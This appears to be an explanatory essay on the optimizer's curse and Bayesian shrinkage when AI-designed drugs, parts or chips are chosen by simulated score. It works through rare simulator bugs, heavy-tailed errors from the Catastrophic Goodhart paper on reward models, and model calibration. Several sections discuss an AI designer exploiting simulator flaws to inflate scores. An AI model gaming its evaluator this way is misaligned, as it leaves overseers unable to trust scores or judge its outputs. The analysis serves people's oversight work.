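# Random noise and exploitable simulator error when AI-designed artifacts are selected by simulated score

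## What is the optimizer's curse, and what does shrinkage repair?

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to turn out worse than its estimate. It arises whenever people estimate several options with some error, choose the one with the highest estimate and expect it to be as good as estimated. This happens even if the estimates are not too high on average, because some will be too high by chance, and the highest is more likely than the rest to be one of those.

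Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about decision analysis, where people rank investments or projects by estimated payoff, but the arithmetic applies to anything people rank by an uncertain number. That includes the many designs that AI systems propose for drugs, machine parts and computer chips, where a computer simulation scores each design and somebody builds the one with the best score. If the simulation's errors behave like random noise, a statistical formula called shrinkage gives the amount by which to discount that score. If a strong search can reach designs that the simulation consistently overrates, the formula can be badly wrong, and most of the difficulty lies in telling which situation applies.

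### Designer, simulator and overseer

The designer is the AI system or optimization algorithm that proposes designs. The overseer is the person or institution that decides whether to accept one. The simulator is a program that takes a design and returns a number, the simulated score. The designer may submit a fixed list of candidates, or it may see each score before proposing the next design. Either way, the overseer gets a pool of scored candidates, and the one with the highest score is the champion.

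Overseers rely on simulators because they often cannot judge a design by looking at it, and because building it is slow or expensive. A modern processor has billions of transistors, so no engineer can tell from the layout how fast the chip will run, how hot it will get or how long it will last. Fabricating a batch to find out takes months, while a simulator may give an answer overnight.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written largely at DeepMind, discusses the general form of this problem. A person may be unable to evaluate an AI system's output because the domain is very technical (machine code), very complex (a folded protein) or slow to show its effects (a new gene in an existing ecosystem). The paper proposes recursive reward modeling, in which AI assistants trained on narrower tasks help the person evaluate a more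 capable system, which can then help evaluate the next. If an AI system writes a novel, for example, the assistants would summarize the plot and check the grammar. A simulator gives similar help with a physical design, because the overseer only has to compare numbers about a chip instead of judging the chip itself.

The proposal assumes that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that if the aided evaluation leaves out one aspect of the outcome, the system under training may push that aspect in any direction. They also leave open whether small mistakes by the assistants grow into larger ones at higher levels. Both concerns apply to simulators. If a simulator computes a chip's speed but ignores its temperature, the designer can propose chips that run too hot, and any error in the simulator directly affects the overseer's choice.

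Some notation makes this precise. The true value of a design, V, is how well it would perform in reality on the measure that matters. The simulated score, S, is the simulator's estimate of V. The difference between them is the error, e, so that

S = V + e.

This equation is true by definition, since e is whatever the simulator gets wrong. The important question is how e varies from one design to the next, which depends on the source of the error.

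### Where the error comes from

Simulators go wrong for quite different reasons:

- Sampling noise. Many simulators use random numbers, for example to set the starting positions of molecules or the arrival times of cars at a junction. A run with a different random seed gives the same design a slightly different score, and averaging over more runs makes the difference smaller.

- Wrong parameters. Somebody has to supply the stiffness of the alloy, the friction of the bearing or the charge on each atom. A wrong value may shift every design's score by about the same amount, or it may favour the designs that depend on that value most.

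- Coarse discretization. The program divides space into cells and time into steps, and treats what happens inside a cell as simpler than it is. Stress at a sharp inner corner changes over a very short distance, so a mesh with large cells tends to underestimate it.

- Missing physics. To save time the program leaves out wear, turbulence, vibration or the water around a protein. Designs for which the omission is harmless get a fair score, and designs that would fail because of the omitted effect get a score that is too high.

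- Software bugs. A bug may have no effect on nearly every design and an enormous effect on a few, such as a mechanism whose parts overlap in a way that the programmer did not foresee.

The score often comes from a surrogate, a fast learned model that replaces a slower simulator or an experiment. A surrogate inherits the errors in its training data and adds its own where those data are sparse.

Of all these, only sampling noise changes when the overseer runs the program again, and fresh noise makes it easy to avoid the curse. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), an online essay that works through Smith and Winkler's argument, describes a person who has two independent unbiased estimates of every option, picks the winner by one and takes its value from the other. On average this person is not disappointed, because the luck that helped the winner in the first set of estimates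 does not affect the second. If the simulator uses random numbers, the overseer can do the same by running the champion again with a new seed. The new score is free of the lucky draw in the old one, but it still contains every error that comes from a wrong parameter, a coarse mesh, an omitted effect or a bug.

Many engineering simulators use no random numbers. They always return exactly the same score for the same design, and their error is a fixed function of the design. Calling such an error random can only be a claim about how it varies across designs. If a simulator scores a thousand brackets of assorted shapes, the mesh nodes fall a little differently in each, some stresses come out too high and some too low, and a plot of the errors may look exactly like noise. If nothing about a bracket's shape predicts whether its error is high or low, treating the error as a random draw does no harm.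 But if brackets with sharp inner corners always get too good a score, the plot may look just as noisy even though the error follows a feature that a designer can put into every bracket it proposes.

Random error, or noise, here means error unrelated to any feature of the design that a search could find and aim for. Systematic error recurs across all designs that share some feature, so a search can aim for it. A flaw is a region of the design space where systematic error makes the simulator score designs far too high. Exploitation means gaining simulated score from a flaw instead of from true value, whether or not the designer intends it. Leike and colleagues mention such bug exploitation alongside AlphaGo's Move 37, a Go move that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. An overseer wants surprising solutions like Move 37 but not exploitation, and can't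 tell them apart by a high score alone.

The optimizer's curse belongs to the benign case. It needs no flaw and no exploitation, only noise and a choice.

### Why the highest score disappoints

Suppose every score is unbiased, meaning that if a design were scored many times with fresh errors, the scores would average out to its true value. An overseer who picks a design before seeing any scores should then expect its score to match its true value on average. Smith and Winkler showed that this is no longer true when the overseer uses the scores to choose.

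Their simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. For any three equally good options with independent normal errors, the expected disappointment is 85% of the errors' standard deviation. With four options it is 103%, and with ten it is 154%. The online essay *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a figure of about 200% for thirty options from Russell and Norvig's textbook.

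The general result has a proof of one line, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out for engineering students. Call the champion w, and call the truly best design b. Nobody knows which design b is, but there is one. Then

S(w) − V(w) ≥ S(w) − V(b) ≥ S(b) − V(b).

The left inequality holds because b is worth at least as much as w, and the right one holds because w has the highest score. The true values alone determine which design is b, so selection does not bias b's score, and the right-hand side averages zero over the errors. The left-hand side, which is the champion's overstatement, must therefore average zero or more. If there is any chance that the overseer picks a design other than the best, this average is positive and the overseer is disappointed on average.

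Three equal options are the worst case, because no estimate, however good, could tell them apart. Smith and Winkler also computed what happens when the three true values lie a distance Δ apart, and here the published numbers were wrong. In Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, they report that a reader, Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants, had found an error in the simulation model behind their Figure 3. With options one standard deviation apart the expected disappointment is 0.54, where the paper had 0.22. At two standard deviations it is 0.21, where the paper had 0.05. The pattern survives, in that the curse weakens as the options move apart, but it weakens much more slowly than the paper suggested. (The old figures still circulate: Ben-Haim's notes, twelve years later, reproduce the uncorrected page.)

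The size of the optimizer's curse also depends on how the errors are correlated. Smith and Winkler consider two options of equal value, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the chosen option looks better than it is by half the fixed amount on average. If both errors always go the same way, the two estimates are always equal, so picking the higher one has no effect and the average overstatement is zero. An error common to all of a simulator's designs, such as a wrong air density that adds two per cent to every wing's lift, therefore doesn't contribute to the curse. It makes every score wrong by the same proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged. Only the part of the error that differs between designs can lead selection to favour overestimated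 ones.

However, the effect persists when all candidates share the same test conditions. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) covers the case where every candidate is scored on the same sequence of observations, as when several machine-learning models are tested on one validation set. If every candidate has an expected score of zero, the expected value of the highest score is still zero or higher. The same applies when an overseer runs every design with the same random seeds.

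Choosing the highest score can still be right despite the curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, stresses that the curse lies in the forecast of how the choice will turn out. Its author reached much the same result independently in a 2007 paper on decision trees with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, and compares the mathematics to that of the winner's curse in auctions. When contractors bid for a job using uncertain cost estimates, the lowest bidder is likely to be the one who underestimated the cost, which is a problem for that bidder. By contrast, someone choosing from a pool of designs whose scores are all equally noisy may well have picked the right design and merely expect too much of it.

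### Shrinkage

Shrinkage estimates the average true value of designs with a given score. An unbiased simulator gives designs with a true value of 1 an average score of 1, but designs that score 1 may have a different average true value. The overseer needs the average true value given the score because, as Smith and Winkler point out, the estimates are known at the moment of decision and the true values are not.

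The two averages differ because ordinary designs outnumber excellent ones. Suppose most designs have a true value near zero and a few are worth 3. A score of 3 can come from a design worth 3 with zero error, or from a design worth 1 with an error of +2. Designs worth 1 are so much more common that many of the scores of 3 will come from them.

To turn this into a formula, let the true values in the pool have mean m and variance var(V). Let the errors have mean zero and variance var(e), and let them be independent of the true values. The variance of the scores is then var(V) + var(e). The covariance between V and S is just var(V), because the error adds nothing to it. The straight line that best predicts V from S goes through the point where both equal m, and its slope is the covariance divided by the variance of S. Hence

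E[V | S] = m + k(S − m), where k = var(V) / (var(V) + var(e)).

E[V | S] is the expected true value of a design given its score. The formula gives the best straight-line prediction of V from S for any distributions with these means and variances, and if V and e are both normal, it gives E[V | S] exactly. The factor k measures how reliable the simulator is for this pool. A perfect simulator has k = 1 and needs no correction. If the errors vary as much as the true values do, k is one half, and the overseer should expect only half of a design's lead over the average to be real. If the scores are nearly all noise, k is close to zero, and the best guess for every design is close to m, whatever its score.

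In Bayesian statistics, the prior is the distribution of true values before any scoring, and the posterior mean is the expected true value after scoring. Shrinkage moves an estimate from the score towards the prior mean, in proportion to how unreliable the score is.

Choosing the design with the highest posterior mean removes the expected disappointment, even when the distributions are not normal. Any given set of scores determines which design is chosen, and the expected true value of that design given those scores is, by definition, its posterior mean. The average surprise is therefore zero for every set of scores. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that choosing by posterior mean also gives decisions at least as good, on average, as choosing by raw score, a point it says Smith and Winkler did not explicitly address. This is because, for any set of scores, the highest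 posterior mean cannot be lower than the posterior mean of the design with the highest raw score.

If the prior is right, picking the highest of a set of posterior means introduces no new bias, because each posterior mean already takes account of everything in the scores. The proof of this answers half of an objection from one commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, who argued that the adjustment only produces new estimates, so either the old ones were careless or the new ones have the same problem. The critics still have a point about the prior, and Ben-Haim also asks where the decision maker would get these distributions.

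The overseer can measure how much the scores vary across a pool of designs, and that variance is the sum of var(V) and var(e). Separating the two requires physical experiments or, failing those, much more accurate simulations. If the overseer tests a few dozen designs picked at random from the pool and plots the measured values against the scores, the slope of the line through the points estimates k directly. These tests cannot show whether the line stays straight out to the champion's score, which lies far beyond the scores of almost every tested design.

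*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* raises and resolves a puzzle about k. If the prior is extremely wide, k is practically 1 and the overseer takes every score at face value. That behaviour normally leads to disappointment, yet the proof implies that the overseer should expect none. This is because, if true values really do spread over a huge range compared with the errors, the best design is much better than the rest, the overseer almost always picks it, and there is hardly any curse to correct. But if the overseer assumes a wide prior out of ignorance and the true values in fact lie close together, the shrinkage is too weak and part of the overstatement remains.

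*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) compares estimates from 167 online experiments at Meta with the results of a replication of each. Plain shrinkage with a single prior cut the average absolute error by about 12% relative to the raw estimates, and a version that lets the amount of shrinkage differ between experiments cut it by about 21%. These gains are real but modest, and they come from a setting that suits the method unusually well. In a randomized experiment, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the main part of the error, unlike a simulator's error, is random by construction, and its variance is easy to compute.

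The correction formula does not include N, the number of designs the designer tried. In the same paper, Mudd and colleagues prove that selection leaves the posterior unchanged when each true value and its estimate are drawn afresh as a pair, as when many different product changes are tested once each, so no further adjustment is needed. A champion with a score of 3 should get the same estimate whether it beat ten rivals or ten million, because more rivals raise the score the champion is likely to reach, and the formula already uses that score. Running one design many times with different seeds and reporting only the best run resembles their second case, in which a single change is tested repeatedly and judged only by the tests that came out well. In that case, the estimate does need an adjustment for selection.

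### When shrinkage changes the choice

If every design has the same prior mean and the same error variance, every design has the same k. Shrinkage then multiplies every design's lead over the average by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. But the overseer now expects less of the top design and may decide not to build it, because a design that looked worth building at its raw score may not cover its cost at the corrected one.

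Shrinkage can change the ranking of designs when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the true values have mean 0 and variance 1. A conventional design scores 3 and comes from a part of the design space where the simulator is fairly accurate, with an error variance of 1. An unusual design scores 5 but comes from a part where the error variance is 4. The factor k is 1/2 for the conventional design and 1/5 for the unusual one, so their expected true values are 1.5 and 1.0. The conventional design is therefore the better choice, and the unusual one would have to score above 7.5 to overtake it.

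Another commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* made the point with boxes of gold coins. Each box is labelled with an estimate of its contents, and the error in the estimate is the difference between two dice rolls. The first box is labelled 50, and its dice are so small that the number is practically exact. Nine more boxes hold 45 coins each, but their errors come from twenty-sided dice, and their labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Five of the nine look better than the first box, and the one labelled 60 looks much better, even though they all hold fewer coins.

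A simulator that is equally noisy everywhere would be rare. Developers calibrate simulators against designs that people have already built and measured, so the scores are usually most reliable near those designs. An AI designer that ranges widely will produce candidates whose scores vary greatly in reliability. Ranking them by raw score favours the candidates with the least reliable scores, because those scores scatter more. Shrinkage corrects this if it uses the right error variance for each design. If an overseer uses one average variance for the whole pool, the ranking stays the same as the ranking by raw score.

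### From a hundred designs to a million

The rest of the argument repeatedly uses one simple case. True values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors are independent of the true values and of each other. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, and k is one half.

The expected highest value among 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51. The champion's expected score is therefore 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5, and its expected true value is half of that, about 1.8. With a million draws, the expected highest value rises to 4.86, so the champion's expected score is about 6.9 and its expected true value is about 3.4.

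| Designs scored | Champion's score | Champion's true value | True value of the best design in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

An overseer who treats the winning design's raw score as its true value overestimates that value by an average of 1.8 in a pool of a hundred and 3.4 in a pool of a million. Shrinkage by the same factor of one half corrects this average error in both pools. The winner's true value is still uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.71 around the corrected estimate. A design that scores 3.5 has a less than one per cent chance of being worth 3.5 or more.

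The last column shows the loss that shrinkage cannot recover. The pool of a million contains a design worth 4.9, but the overseer ends up with one worth 3.4 because noise in the scores ranked the better design lower. To find it, the overseer would need a more accurate simulator or real tests of several designs near the top.

The overstatement grows slowly because the expected maximum of N standard normal draws is at most √(2 ln N). Let M be that maximum. For any positive t, Jensen's inequality gives exp(t·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(t·M)]. The right-hand side is at most the sum of E[exp(t·X)] over all N draws X, which is N·exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N). It is 3.03 for a hundred draws and 5.26 for a million, compared with exact values of 2.51 and 4.86, and the gap closes slowly as N grows. Doubling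 the bound requires raising N to the fourth power, for example from a hundred designs to a hundred million.

For other variances, the champion's expected overstatement is E[M] × var(e) / sd(score), and its expected lead in true value over the average design is E[M] × var(V) / sd(score). A poor simulator therefore adds more overstatement than a long search does. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the best of a hundred designs scores about 7.9 but has a true value of about 0.8.

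As N rises, the search finds a better design, but the raw score also overstates that design's value by more, and the two quantities grow in a fixed ratio. In this model, true value rises more and more slowly with search effort but never falls, so an overseer who applies the correction has no reason to ask the designer to stop, apart from the cost of computing. If real tests show that true value does fall, the error cannot be the kind of noise that the model describes.

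### What the calculation assumes

The worked example rests on several assumptions, and shrinkage in general needs most of them.

- The errors average zero over the designs in the pool. A constant offset is harmless if the overseer knows its size and subtracts it.

- The error is unrelated to the true value and to any feature of a design that the designer could find and aim for. In the terms used above, all of it is random error.

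- The errors of different designs are independent. Errors that move together would make the expected overstatement smaller than the table shows, and the best estimate for one design would then draw on the scores of the others as well.

- True values and errors both follow normal distributions, so that very large errors are extremely rare. A simulator that is nearly always accurate and very occasionally wrong by a huge amount breaks this assumption even if its errors are random in every other respect.

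- The overseer knows m, var(V) and var(e), and knows var(e) separately for each kind of design if some kinds are harder to simulate than others.

- A longer search means more draws from the same population. The millionth design comes from the same distribution as the first, with the same spread of true values and the same spread of errors. A designer that learns from the scores and moves towards whatever raised them is not sampling in this way.

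## When does shrinkage fail?

A designer that learns from the scores can break the assumptions behind shrinkage. But shrinkage can also fail when the designer only draws designs at random, because a single rare flaw in the simulator is enough if the pool of designs is large.

### One design in 100,000

In the base case, true values and noise both follow a standard normal distribution, and k is one half. Suppose the simulator also has a bug that affects one design in 100,000 and adds 10 to its score. The bug is unrelated to quality, so the affected designs have the same distribution of true values as the rest.

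A pool of a million designs contains about ten flawed ones. Their scores centre on 10 with a standard deviation of 1.41, and the highest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the best-scoring flawed design reaches about 10 + 1.54 × 1.41, or 12.2. The best unflawed design scores about 6.9, so the top-scoring design overall is almost certainly flawed. An overseer who applies the usual factor of one half expects it to be worth 6.1, but its expected true value is 1.1, which is half of its score after subtracting the 10 points the flaw adds.

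That is worse than the 1.8 that a pool of a hundred designs yields. It equals the figure for a pool of ten, because the flawed designs outscore all the others in the pool of a million, so the search effectively chooses among only ten.

| Designs scored | Chance that the pool contains a flawed design | Champion's expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 2.5 |
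| 100,000 | 63% | 1.3 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 1.1 |
| 100,000,000 | practically 100% | 2.3 |

Between ten thousand designs and about 300,000, more searching produces a worse champion, which can't happen in the base case. A pool of 300,000 holds about three flawed designs, which is enough for one of them to win nearly every time but too few to offer much choice. In larger pools the true value climbs again, but slowly, because the designer has more flawed designs to choose from. The designer would have to score a hundred billion designs to get back to 3.4, the true value that a simulator without the flaw delivers from a million.

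A flaw smaller than 10 can also decide the outcome, and the size needed falls as the search gets longer. In a pool of a million, the best flawed design overtakes the best unflawed one, on average, once the flaw adds more than about 4.7 to its score. In a pool of a hundred million, the threshold drops to about 3.5, because the longer search turns up more flawed designs, so the best of them scores closer to the best unflawed design even without the flaw's effect.

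Routine validation would almost certainly miss this. The flaw raises the average error by 0.0001 and the variance of the errors from 1 to 1.001, so k falls only from 0.5 to 0.4998. If the overseer estimates k by testing fifty designs picked at random, the chance that any of them is flawed is about 1 in 2,000. The estimate will be near 0.5, which is accurate for the pool as a whole but not for the champion.

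### A score that is too good

The correct estimate has to allow for the possibility that a design is flawed. Let q be the probability that a design with score s is flawed. If it is unflawed, its expected true value is s/2, and if it is flawed, (s − 10)/2. Averaging the two gives

E[V | S = s] = s/2 − 5q.

q follows from Bayes' rule. Before scoring, the odds that a design is flawed are 1 to 99,999. A score of s multiplies these odds by the ratio of a normal density centred on 10 to one centred on 0, both with variance 2. This ratio is exp(5s − 25), so the log odds after scoring are 5s − 36.5. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 148.

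| Score | Chance that the design is flawed | Ordinary shrinkage | Correct expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | under 0.1% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6.5 | 2% | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 18% | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 7.3 | 50% | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 97% | 4.0 | −0.9 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 12.2 | over 99.9% | 6.1 | 1.1 |

The two estimates agree up to a score of about 6. The correct one peaks at about 3.2 near a score of 6.5, then falls sharply because each extra point is stronger evidence of a flaw than of quality. Above a score of about 7.3, a design is more likely to be flawed than not. A design that scores 8 has a lower expected true value than one picked without a simulator, because flawed designs normally score 10 and one that scores only 8 is probably poor. The estimate then rises again, but it doesn't return to 3.2 until the score passes 16, which the best of ten flawed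 designs will almost never do.

The posterior mean therefore no longer always rises with the score, so ranking designs by it differs from ranking them by score. An overseer who knew the size and frequency of the flaw would pass over the highest-scoring designs and choose one with a score close to 6.5. The expected true value of that choice from a pool of a million designs is about 3.1, slightly below the 3.4 available without the flaw. The number of designs still does not appear in the formula for the posterior mean. A longer search only makes the top-scoring design more likely to fall in the range of scores where ordinary shrinkage is wrong.

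### Light tails and heavy tails

Real flaws vary in size, and it matters a good deal how common the very large ones are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for language models that developers train to score highly on a reward model, a neural network that imitates human judgements of quality. They write the proxy score as the true value plus an error, S = V + e, and ask what happens to the average true value of everything scoring above a threshold t as t goes to infinity. Raising the threshold has much the same effect as picking the champion from an ever larger pool.

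Whether shrinkage fails depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how fast the probability of an error larger than x falls as x grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while a distribution in which this probability falls like 1/x³ is heavy-tailed.

Their theorem for heavy tails has these conditions:

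- The error and the true value are independent.

- The true value has a finite mean.

- The error is subexponential. This is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and means that when the sum of two independent errors is enormous, one of them is nearly always responsible for almost all of it.

- The tail of the true value is lighter than the tail of the error by more than a factor of t.

Under these conditions, as t increases, the average true value of the designs that score above t approaches the average of the whole population, so in the limit selecting by score is no better on average than picking a design at random. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

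With a 1/x³ error tail, being better by one unit hardly helps a design pass a high threshold. To score above 20, a design worth 0 needs an error above 20 and a design worth 1 needs an error above 19, which is only 17% more likely. At a threshold of 200, the advantage shrinks to 1.5%. Designs good enough to reach the threshold mostly on merit exist in principle, but they are far rarer than mediocre designs with one very large error. The selected designs are then a nearly random sample of the population. The proof follows the same reasoning, dividing the possible true values into four ranges and showing that none of them can move the average away from the population mean.

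With normal errors, by contrast, an error above 19 is about 300 million times more likely than one above 20, so a design that is better by one unit is far more likely to pass the threshold. The theorem for light tails requires the ratio of the chance of an error above t + 1 to the chance of an error above t to approach zero as t grows. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has a finite mean and no upper bound, the average true value of the designs above the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises.

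Exponential errors fall between the cases covered by the two theorems. They are light-tailed, but the probability of a larger error falls by the same factor with each extra unit, so raising the threshold doesn't increase the advantage of being one unit better. If true values are standard normal and errors are exponential with a standard deviation of 1, the average true value of artifacts scoring above the threshold levels off at 1 as the threshold rises.

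The example with the rare bug satisfies the conditions for the reassuring theorem, since its error is a mixture of two normal distributions and does not depend on the true value. Designs therefore do get better without bound as their scores go to infinity. The slow rise at the bottom of the table shows this improvement, but it comes much too late to help an overseer whose best design scores 12.2.

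The error must also be independent of the true value, and this condition is easily violated. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every true value. True values are standard normal. The simulator is exact for designs with true values above 1 or below −1, and for those in between the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. Although every error is either zero or normal, high scores come almost entirely from the middle group, because a mediocre design with a large error is much more common than an outstanding design. As the score rises, the expected true value approaches 1, not zero as they state, because within the middle group the designs closest to 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score. Their point still holds, since the expected value stays bounded however high the score. A simulator could behave like this if its developers tuned it on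 excellent designs and known failures, and it is imprecise for everything in between.

They also tried to find out which kind of error reward models have by looking at the distribution of scores from two of them, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter language model Pythia and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They fed both models 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and gave Starling 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. A language model that produced the best of these sequences one time in a hundred would raise its average reward only slightly, by less than 0.03.

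This is fairly good evidence that these two reward models have light tails. It is indirect, because the experiment measured scores rather than errors, and no search can cover the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also note that in earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, strong optimization against small reward models lowered true quality, which would not happen if errors were light-tailed and independent. They think the errors most likely depend on quality, in which case the assumption that fails in practice is independence, not light tails.

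We can infer little about physics simulators from this evidence about reward models. A reward model is a network fitted to human preferences, and its output tends to stay in a modest range even on nonsense. A physics simulator divides by small distances and adds up thousands of time steps, and a step that is slightly too long can create spurious energy and amplify it until the numbers overflow. No program with a finite number of possible inputs has a strictly heavy-tailed error, but as Kwa and colleagues note for reward models, a distribution that looks heavy-tailed over the range that matters has the same practical effect. Whether the error looks heavy-tailed over that range depends on the simulator.

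### Why more runs do not help

Rerunning the champion with a new seed removes only the luck from its score. In the example with the bug, the champion's score of 12.2 is made up, on average, of 1.1 in true value, 1.1 in lucky noise and 10 from the bug. A second run returns about 11.1, which is still 10 too high.

Averaging many runs of every design can increase the overestimate if the overseer does not suspect a flaw. Suppose all the noise comes from random seeds, and the overseer averages a hundred runs of each of the million designs. The noise variance drops from 1 to 0.01, and k rises to 0.99. The champion is still a flawed design, now with a score of about 11.5 and a true value of about 1.5. Its true value is slightly higher than before because the scores now rank the ten flawed designs more accurately. But the overseer now believes the simulator is nearly perfect and shrinks the score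 only to 11.4. This estimate is 9.9 too high, compared with 5.0 for a single run per design.

If the overseer treats the variation between runs as the whole error, extra runs will make the overseer more confident in the scores without making them more accurate. The one use of the extra runs is to reveal outliers. With the noise gone, nearly all of the million scores lie below 5 and about ten lie near 10, with none in between. That gap is a reason to investigate the ten, though it doesn't show what is special about them.

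### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian statistician can fairly object that none of these cases counts against Bayesian correction. Smith and Winkler proved that choosing by posterior mean removes the expected disappointment for any joint distribution of true values and scores, including one in which the simulator has flaws. In the example, the overseer with the right posterior picked a design scoring about 6.5, expected a true value of about 3.1 and got 3.1 on average. The other overseer used a formula that wrongly assumed every error came from one normal distribution.

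The objection is correct, but the guarantee holds only when the error model is right, so the question becomes whether the overseer can know the right model. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg et al., 2026) cites two related results from decision theory. Free evidence never lowers the expected payoff of a coherent Bayesian, but it can lower the expected payoff of someone whose beliefs rule out the truth.

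Knowing that flaws exist is not enough either. Suppose an overseer has learned from experience that one design in 100,000 scores 10 points too high, and applies the correct formula for that. But the simulator has a different, equally rare bug that adds 20. The champion now scores about 22.2. The overseer concludes that the champion is flawed, subtracts 10, halves the rest and expects a true value of 6.1, but it is 1.1. The expected and true values are the same as before, so an overseer who corrects for the known bug makes the same mistake with the unknown one.

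A more cautious overseer could assume that flaws may be of any size and give the error a heavy tail. By the heavy-tail theorem, sufficiently extreme scores then get an estimate close to the population average. This is a safeguard, but it would also lead the overseer to dismiss a design that scored extremely well because the AI had found a new working principle, the engineering equivalent of AlphaGo's Move 37.

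An overseer cannot tell from the scores alone which attitude is right. Suppose a second simulator has no bug, but one in 100,000 of the designs it scores exploits some overlooked principle and is really worth 10 more than it otherwise would be. In a pool of a million, the scores have exactly the same distribution as in the example with the bug. About ten designs again score near 10, and the champion again scores about 12.2. But this champion is worth 11.1 on average, while the champion in the example with the bug is worth 1.1. Ordinary shrinkage predicts 6.1 for both, which is 5 too high with the bug and 5 too low without it. The overseer could score another billion designs and still not know which case applied, because telling them apart requires real tests or knowledge of how the simulator goes wrong.

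### Learning the discrepancy from real tests

Statisticians have a standard way of combining the two. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed to correct a simulator with real measurements while allowing for the simulator being wrong even at its best settings. In the notation that O'Hagan later used, the real measurement z on the i-th tested design x is

z_i = η(x_i, θ) + δ(x_i) + ε_i.

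Here η(x, θ) is the simulator's output for design x when its unknown physical parameters, such as a coefficient of friction, have the values θ. The discrepancy δ(x) is the gap between simulator and reality that remains at the chosen parameter values, and ε is the measurement error of the real test. If the simulated score S is η(x, θ), then δ is the error e with its sign reversed, so adding δ to the score gives the true value.

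This improves on ordinary shrinkage because δ depends on the design. A factor like k pulls every score towards the mean in the same proportion, while δ can be zero for most designs and large and negative for those with sharp inner corners. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave δ a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over functions that makes similar designs likely to have similar discrepancies. The measurements then update the beliefs about θ and δ together. Kennedy and O'Hagan illustrated the method with data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Siberia.

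The simulator parameter θ and the discrepancy term δ can compensate for each other. Let r(x) be the system's real behaviour and η(x, θ) the simulator's output. For any value of θ, even an absurd one, setting δ(x) = r(x) − η(x, θ) makes the model fit reality perfectly. Unlimited measurements would therefore reveal the sum of η and δ over the tested range, but not how much of the simulator's error comes from a wrong parameter and how much from missing physics. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable.

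Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) worked this out for a machine simple enough to check by hand, and O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives some of the numbers. The simulator assumes that the work done is βx, where x is the effort put in and β is the machine's efficiency. The true efficiency is 0.65, but the real machine loses some work to friction, so its output is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). Anyone who ignores the discrepancy and fits a straight line to measurements between x = 0.1 and x = 4 gets these results:

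| Number of measurements | Estimated efficiency | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 |
| unlimited | 0.565 | 0 |

The estimate never approaches the true value of 0.65, and more data only make the analyst more confident in the wrong value. With 91 measurements, the estimate is already more than six standard deviations from the true value. The estimate also depends on where the measurements are taken. With unlimited data, it is 0.605 if all the measurements lie below x = 2, and 0.529 if they all lie between 2 and 6.

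Adding a Gaussian process for δ makes the estimate of β much more uncertain, as it should be, although it still misses 0.65. Predictions of the machine's output inside the tested range become accurate and improve with more data. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) supports this with a consistency proof, and notes that the method predicts the physical response more dependably than it estimates parameters. An overseer who only wants to know how well a design works can tolerate the confusion between θ and δ if the design resembles ones already tested.

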